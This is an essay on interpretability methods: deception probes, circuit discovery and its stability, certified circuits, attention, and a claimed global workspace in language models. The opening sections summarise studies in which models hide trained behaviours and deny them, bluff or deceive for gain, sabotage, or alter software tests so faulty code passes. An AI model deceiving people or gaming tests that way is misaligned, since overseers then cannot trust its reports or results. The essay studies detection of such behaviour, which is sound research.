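We can often infer what an animal believes because we know roughly what it wants. If a hungry dog runs to a cupboard, it probably expects food there. Researchers are unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals, and in a conversation the model does little except produce text. A probe for belief could help settle whether Gemini believed that it was Qwen. But to validate that probe, researchers would need examples in which they already knew what a model believed.

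Training a truth probe on a model that follows honest instructions creates a related difficulty, because the true answer is always the one the instructions call for. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that labels for truth and labels for the prescribed answer are then identical, so they produce the same probe. When the instructions call for lies, the two sets of labels are opposite, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.3 for the truth must have one of 0.7 for the prescribed answer. This is Klein's nuisance with a training correlation of 1, and more data of the same kind would not help. The paper found that the truth was still recoverable from the activations, so the fault lay in the training examples.

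Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the labelling problem. The most useful one for current models is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. If that reasoning includes a stated intention to deceive, the label is fairly clear. But a detector tested only on such cases might be detecting written mentions of deception, and could miss a model that deceived without writing about it.

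Later studies have improved the examples. *Did you lie?* (2026) trained 13 model versions to hide a behaviour, such as avoiding requests for meat recipes. Each version discusses the behaviour in its written reasoning and denies it when asked. The written reasoning is much better evidence of a known falsehood than a role-play prompt, but the study does not test deception without written reasoning.

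*The Point of No Return* (2026) instead put models in five situations where deception would benefit them, including a bluffing game and a car sale, without telling them to deceive. The researchers knew all the facts of each situation, so they could label deceptive moves mechanically. The lack of an instruction to lie gives less reason to suspect role-play, but some suspicion remains because bluffing is part of the game. The labels also record only what the model did, not whether it was a reflex.

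Probes can perform well once the examples are labeled. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), most probes on the largest models had AUROCs above 0.90 in a test for sabotage. For another test, on politically sensitive questions, a language model judged which answers contained falsehoods. A model can give a false answer because its training data were false, so success on this test would not by itself show that a probe can distinguish lying from being wrong.

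A detector trained on simple lies might work perfectly well on strategic deception, but nobody could demonstrate this without agreed examples. Smith and colleagues do not predict that such detectors will fail. They suggest that researchers might make more progress by choosing behaviours they can check, such as altering a software test so that faulty code passes. Such behaviours would be a sensible working definition of deception, as long as nobody reported the results as detecting deception in general.

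### What a thermometer for networks would need

A thermometer gives a single number that anyone can compare with another thermometer's reading. It also lets us predict that when two objects touch, the one with the higher reading will cool and the other will warm. What kind of instrument would do this for a neural network?

A probe trained on people's labels is not yet such an instrument, and is more like a program trained to reproduce people's reports of how hot things feel. The program could be more consistent than any one person, because it would average out people's random mistakes. But if everyone had given their reports just after taking their hands out of hot water, it would label lukewarm water as cool.

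Thermometry nevertheless began with touch, so it is reasonable for a probe to start from labels. It is less clear whether a probe can become reliable enough to correct them. Regnault's requirement of comparability would be a good first test. Probes for the same concept, built from different texts and wordings, should rank new examples in the same order. Noël's directions do badly on a similar check. Two directions from the same wording had a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction, but two from different wordings had a cosine of only 0.37.

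Several probes could agree because they all track the same irrelevant factor, so a probe's score should also predict something that did not go into its labels, as thermometer readings predict which of two touching objects will cool. Researchers can alter activations along the probe's direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the concept implies. When Tiwari and colleagues removed features that mattered to both the truth probe and the answer, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False". The effect was consistent but did not make the model more accurate, so the removed features seem to reflect a tendency to answer "True" more than honesty.

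Deception may also not correspond to any single quantity inside a network. One temperature scale works for all objects because they can all exchange heat with one another, but bluffing in a game and hiding a forbidden trade may not have a common cause in the network. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program need not represent discovered attacks anywhere, because each one could arise separately from its search for good moves. If deception were like that, a person could recognize the pattern in a model's behaviour, but there would be no representation of it for a probe to detect.

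It may be too early to ask for a number. Olah and Jermyn observe in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* that young sciences are often qualitative. For example, biologists had to discover cells before doctors could count white blood cells. The history of temperature fits this pattern. This is a reason for researchers to explore what a network contains without insisting on a score, provided they say what evidence would show a description to be wrong.

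For some concepts, researchers could start on the comparability test now. They could train one probe on restaurant reviews and another on film reviews, both to detect positive opinion, and check whether the two rank a set of book reviews similarly. For deception, they would first have to agree on which examples belong in the test set.

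## Explaining a network's behaviour by its internal parts

A probe can show that a network's activations carry a concept, but not how the network produces its behaviour. To explain the behaviour, researchers look for a *circuit*, a subset of the network's components said to produce it. They find a circuit by changing components and observing how the network's behaviour changes, which is stronger evidence than reading activations. But they have to define the behaviour before they can test which components produce it.

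### How researchers find a circuit

One much-studied behaviour is completing a sentence with the right name. Given "Then, Lisa and Sara went to the garden. Lisa gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Sara". A typical search has five steps:

1. Write prompts that call for the behaviour, usually by putting different names and places into a few templates.
2. Write a corrupted version of each prompt that calls for a different answer. If the second sentence begins with "Sara", the answer becomes "Lisa".
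3. Choose a metric, such as how much more probable the model makes "Sara" than "Lisa".
4. Run the model on the original prompt, but give one connection the value it had on the corrupted prompt. This is called *patching*. If the metric falls a lot, the connection matters.
5. Keep the connections that matter most, patch all the others, and check that the behaviour survives.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the full model favours "Sara" by 0.70 on the original prompt and by −0.50 on the corrupted one, a difference of 1.20. When only the circuit can respond to the original prompt, the model favours "Sara" by 0.58, which is 1.08 above the corrupted result. The circuit's *faithfulness* is 1.08 / 1.20 = 0.90.

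Language models have too many connections to patch one by one, so most methods estimate each effect. The simplest multiplies the change in a connection's activation by how steeply the metric changes with that activation (the slope). A popular refinement, EAP-IG, averages the slope over several steps between the two prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out that this can give the wrong estimate of a connection's effect. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 while the slope is 1, then from 1 to 10 while the slope is 0.1. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 10 by the average slope of 0.55 and gets 5.5. Multiplying each change by its own slope gives the real effect, 1 × 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. Their method uses the second calculation, and its circuits were at least as stable as those from EAP-IG when Wu and colleagues drew new prompts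 from the same template.

The researcher's definition of the behaviour shapes the first three steps, before anyone patches a connection. The corrupted prompt serves the same purpose as the control task in an experiment on stopping. Both prompts in the example call for a name, so a component that makes the model produce a name instead of a number will behave the same way on both and be left out of the circuit. If the corrupted prompt were about the weather, the circuit would probably include that component.

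### Circuits that change with the prompts

If a circuit explains a behaviour, rewording the prompts should not change the circuit much. Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this for circuits found with EAP-IG in GPT-2 small, from 2019, and two versions of the newer Llama-3.2-1B. The behaviours were choosing the right name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing "from the year 1142 to the year 11" with a later year.

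The overlap of two circuits is the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of nine connections each that share eight have an overlap of 8/10, or 0.8. A circuit's error is the share of prompts on which it gives a different answer from the full model.

| Change to the prompts | Average overlap | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw from the same prompts, allowing repeats | 0.56 | 0.44 |
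| Generate new prompts of the same kind | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrase | 0.80 | 0.15 |

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) cite this study as evidence that circuits change markedly when researchers paraphrase the prompts. The study's figures show a weaker effect. Paraphrasing changed the circuits least of the methods tested, although Méloux's team did not try it on verb agreement. Redrawing from the same prompts changed them most. This may be partly because a redrawn set contains less information, since it leaves out about 37 per cent of the prompts on average and repeats others.

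On the naming task, the method found seven circuits for one Llama model under different settings, and each failed to match the model's output on at least 69 per cent of prompts. These circuits were poor explanations whether or not they were stable, so the differences between them are better evidence about the method than about the model. The results for years are more worrying, because five settings gave circuits with the same error of 0.20 but their overlap with the median circuit ranged from 0.09 to 0.57.

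Wording had a much larger effect when Wu and colleagues looked for a separate circuit for each prompt. They tested GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts about verb agreement, written from several templates. The circuits fell into two groups, depending on the template, with much in common within each group and almost nothing shared between them. Circuits also differed between templates in the naming and year tasks, and in a second model. Averaging over all the prompts would hide these differences, because it would produce much the same mixture each time. That may be why Méloux and colleagues found more stability.

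The dependence on templates makes it hard to predict the effect of altering a circuit. For example, Wu's team found a circuit that encouraged plural verbs in one prompt, but when they patched it in another prompt, the model favoured singular verbs.

One hope was that models trained to use few connections might rely on one circuit for every wording of a task. In such models, circuits for different wordings overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks, so the models may have been reusing the same components for everything. Without the comparison across tasks, which is the kind Campbell and Fiske recommended, the greater overlap between wordings would have looked like success.

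Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. By this definition, verb agreement in GPT-2 small might be two tasks. The definition could help researchers predict which prompts a change to the network will affect. But the researchers found these circuits with a metric that compares singular verbs with plural ones, so they started from the ordinary definition of verb agreement.

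They also concede that nobody has a principled way to decide which templates engage the same circuit, which is the abstraction problem again. Two circuits with no connections in common might carry out the same steps in different parts of the network, and a low overlap can't show whether they do. Wu's team infer from the separate circuits that the model uses redundant algorithms, but the low overlaps are not enough to support that conclusion.

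### What a certified circuit guarantees

Anani and colleagues propose a way to make circuits stable. They start with a set of examples that defines a concept, such as 50 photographs of African crocodiles, and any method of finding circuits. They delete each example with probability 0.6, run the method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. They include a component in the certified circuit if they are confident that more than 95 per cent of such runs would select it. If they are confident that more than 95 per cent would reject it, they certify that it is not part of the circuit. Otherwise, they abstain from certifying it either way and leave it out.

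Suppose somebody then replaces one photograph. That photograph is missing from 60 per cent of the runs anyway, so at most 40 per cent can change. A component that more than 95 per cent of runs selected before must still appear in more than 55 per cent. After two replacements, only 36 per cent of runs are sure to be unaffected (0.6²), so up to 64 per cent could change and the guarantee no longer holds. The general formula for the number of edits it allows, rounded down, is:

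r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p

where τ is the required share of runs (0.95) and p is the probability of deletion (0.6).

The guarantee holds with 99.9 per cent confidence, but its scope is limited. The proof shows that most runs would still make the same decision about a certified component, and it does not cover components on which the method abstained. The guarantee allows only one edit for images. For language tasks it allows between 8 and 59, because the researchers delete 95 or 99 per cent of prompts in each run. They list 100 prompts per task, so a run with 99 per cent deletion uses one prompt on average. Even 59 edits would not cover rewriting all 100 prompts from a new template, the change that mattered most in Wu's experiments.

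A stable circuit may also represent the wrong thing, just as a reliable score in psychology need not be valid. If all 50 photographs show water, most runs will probably select a component that responds to water, and the method will certify it. Anani's team claim that their circuits "provably reflect the concept", but the theorem proves only that the circuits are stable.

They offer accuracy as further evidence. On ordinary photographs, the certified circuits were right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for ordinary circuits and 78 per cent for the whole network. On photographs chosen to fool image classifiers, the certified circuits were right 94 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for ordinary circuits and 7 per cent for the whole network.

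However, the researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that classified every image as a crocodile would score 100 per cent. The score is a hit rate, and without a false-alarm rate it is hard to interpret, as were the results of many experiments on attention that had the same omission. The circuit also can't faithfully represent what the whole network does with the images if it recognizes 94 per cent of them and the network recognizes only 7 per cent.

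This problem mostly doesn't affect the language results, because the correct answer varies from prompt to prompt. On new prompts of the same kind, certified and ordinary circuits were both 100 per cent accurate, and the certified ones used 38 to 75 per cent fewer connections.

### Several explanations of one network

Even when a circuit is stable and faithful, other circuits may explain the same behaviour. In an invented example, a network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer 1 if exactly one of them is 1 (the XOR function). The network has four internal neurons. It adds the outputs of the first three, subtracts the output of the fourth, and answers 1 if the total is at least 1.

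| Inputs | First only | Second only | Either | Both | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One researcher sets the neurons "Either" and "Both" to 0. The network still gets every answer right, so she concludes that it checks for the first input alone or the second alone. Another researcher sets "First only" and "Second only" to 0. He also finds no errors, and concludes that the network checks for either input but not both. Their circuits have no neurons in common and use different algorithms.

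Removing one neuron at a time would also be misleading. Without "Both", the network wrongly answers 1 when both inputs are 1, so "Both" seems essential. Yet removing "Both" and "Either" together causes no errors.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found rival explanations of the same network's behaviour. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR perfectly. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit. Many circuits reproduced its answers without error, and the neurons in a single circuit could have several consistent interpretations.

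A stricter test starts with an algorithm and looks for its steps in the network. In the invented network, the algorithm "either but not both" has a step that computes "either". A researcher runs the network on the inputs 1, 0, but gives the "Either" neuron the value it had for 0, 0. The algorithm predicts an output of 0, but the network outputs 1 because "First only" is still active, so the test exposes the second route. The share of such swaps in which the algorithm and network agree is called *interchange intervention accuracy*. In the trained network, two different algorithms each scored 100 per cent in more than one place.

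Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test depends heavily on how researchers are allowed to transform a network's activations. One step of an algorithm may be spread across many neurons. To find it, researchers transform the activations with a reversible function called an *alignment map*, swap part of the result, and transform it back. Most studies allow only linear maps. Sutter's team prove that if researchers allow any reversible map, they can match any network to any algorithm perfectly. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations.

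A flexible map can do the computation that the network is supposed to do. Suppose a neuron in an untrained network has activations of 0.3 for the inputs 0, 0; 0.7 for 0, 1; 0.1 for 1, 0; and 0.9 for 1, 1. No single threshold separates the first activation from the other three, so a researcher who may use only a threshold will not find "either" in this neuron. If she may use a lookup table, she can list 0.3 as "no" and the others as "yes". But the table would then be computing "either" from a neuron that only gives each of the four inputs a different activation.

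Sutter and colleagues got the same kind of result with real language models. On the naming task, their maps reached 100 per cent accuracy in untrained models with random weights.

These results go further than the abstraction problem. Whether three sorts of magnet count as one kind can depend on what we want to explain, but Méloux and colleagues kept the purpose and the level of detail fixed. The explanations they found are therefore rival answers to the same question.

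For the invented network, the best reply is that both researchers are partly right. The network has two routes, and the researchers disagreed because each stopped after finding one. This reply doesn't help when two algorithms both pass the stricter test on the whole network. Méloux's team suggest that researchers might then accept any explanation that lets them predict or control the network, adopt stricter criteria, or require several kinds of evidence to agree.

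XOR also has only four possible inputs, so there are few cases where a wrong algorithm could fail. More complex behaviour should rule out more algorithms, but there are also more places to look for them in a larger network.

Researchers can avoid Sutter's result by allowing only linear maps, because the proof then no longer applies. But this assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways. A better option may be to ask how complicated a map has to be for an algorithm to fit the network. Sutter's team found that as a language model trained, simpler maps were enough to reach perfect accuracy on the naming task. Researchers could therefore compare a trained network with an untrained one. If an algorithm fits both equally well with equally simple maps, the fit is no evidence that the trained network learned it.

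### What "attention" means in a transformer

The word "attention" has an exact meaning in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. For the piece of text it is processing, the network computes a list of numbers called a query, q. Each piece that it can draw on has a key, k, and a value, v, which are also lists of numbers. The weight on piece i is:

wᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

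Here d is the length of the key, and the sum covers all the available pieces. The network multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. The formula defines attention, much as strict operationism would require, so nobody needs to infer it from response times.

It is still unclear what the attention weights explain. Suppose q · k / √d is 2 for one piece of text and 1 for another, so their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If their values are 0.1 and 2, the first contributes 0.07 to the result and the second 0.54. The network "attends" mostly to the first piece but gets most of the result from the second. In later layers, each piece also carries information from other pieces, so a large weight on the word "garden" does not necessarily mean that the network is using that word.

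In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that attention is not explanation. They found that attention weights often correlated poorly with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could give the same prediction. In a reply later that year, Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter argued that this conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model. For example, changing the weights after training does not show that the model could have learned those weights. Both papers studied pre-transformer networks with attention added to them.

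Barez and colleagues treat this dispute as part of the field's history and compare it with earlier arguments about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter to a classifier. The two sides never agreed on a definition of explanation, but the question has become less pressing for people who study circuits. They can use a large weight as a hint about where to look, then patch the component to see whether it matters.

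The formula also leaves out the overall amount of attention, which is part of what researchers mean by attention in animals. The weights always add up to 1, so they can describe only how attention is divided. Ghosh and Maunsell's monkeys became more attentive on both sides at once when they expected a larger reward, and nothing in the weights corresponds directly to that increase.

### Looking for a global workspace

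Researchers have also looked for a global workspace in language models. Global workspace theory links consciousness to making information widely available in the brain. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) report something similar, which they call the J-space, in a band of middle layers. The model can put the contents of the J-space into words. They found it with the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly.

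The claim assumes a definition of conscious access. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the company's summary of its researchers' study, describes consciously accessible brain activity as activity that people can describe, control and use for deliberate reasoning. This definition concerns how information can be used and leaves open whether there is any experience. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the study, concludes that the results do not show whether Claude, Anthropic's model, has subjective experience.

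The first part of the definition is the hardest to use as evidence. If researchers select representations because they influence which words the model produces, the model will unsurprisingly be able to report them. Text is also a language model's only output in ordinary conversation, whereas a person can catch a ball without being able to say how. Control and reasoning are better tests. A representation might influence the next word but be useless for solving a problem, and researchers could test this by changing it.

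Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, discussed the study with Anthropic before it came out. Their model inspired much of the work, according to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write that the report was still changing during these discussions, partly in response to their questions.

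Such exchanges can expose weak tests before publication. They also mean the same theory influenced both the search and the review. Supporters of a rival theory, such as one that requires a system to represent its own mental states, might have asked for different experiments.

A sceptic could object, as Davoody Benı does, that a sign of consciousness may mean something different in a system built differently from us. Researchers can measure exactly how far a change in the J-space spreads through a network, but global workspace theory gives them no reason to call one distance global and a shorter one local.

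### What full access to a network changes

When Herman and colleagues silenced the superior colliculus, they did not record from visual cortex. In an artificial network, researchers can record every part in a single run, so they don't have to wonder whether the important change happened in a part they didn't record.

Researchers can also repeat a network's run exactly. Two recordings from a monkey may differ because its brain changed between them. If a network's weights are fixed, a change in the network can't explain why two prompts engage different circuits. Results can still vary between prompts, though, and researchers want to generalize beyond the prompts they wrote, just as psychologists want to generalize beyond the participants they tested. Méloux and colleagues therefore treat a circuit as a statistical estimate.

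Changing one component is more precise than injecting a drug, which may spread to neighbouring tissue. But a patched network may be in a state it would never reach by itself, and researchers must choose what replaces the normal activation. In one of Méloux's tests on years, patching with values from the corrupted prompt gave a circuit with an error of 0.20. Patching with an average for each position in the text gave a circuit twice as large, with an error of 0.41.

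The biggest advantage is that people can build a network whose mechanism they already know. A programmer can choose an algorithm and set the weights so that the network carries it out, as in the invented XOR network. If a method for finding circuits returns only one of that network's two routes, we know the method has missed something. Neuroscientists have no such brain on which to check their methods. Testing a method on a known network removes part of the circularity, because the evidence for the method no longer comes from the explanations it was meant to find.

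The check is less informative about trained networks, which may use one component for many purposes. A programmer would usually avoid this, so a method that works on built networks could fail on trained ones without warning. Gmelin's thermometer likewise worked well until the mercury froze. The programmer also knows which algorithm she had in mind, but the XOR experiments suggest that her finished network might fit a second algorithm equally well.

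Access to a network's internal parts does not help a researcher decide what to explain. Suppose she wants to find the circuit for refusal in a language model. The model might decline both to help with a weapon and to give its opinion of a politician. If prompts for these two requests lead her to different circuits, she may have found two mechanisms for one behaviour or two behaviours that are both called refusal, and she might not be able to tell which even if she recorded every activation.
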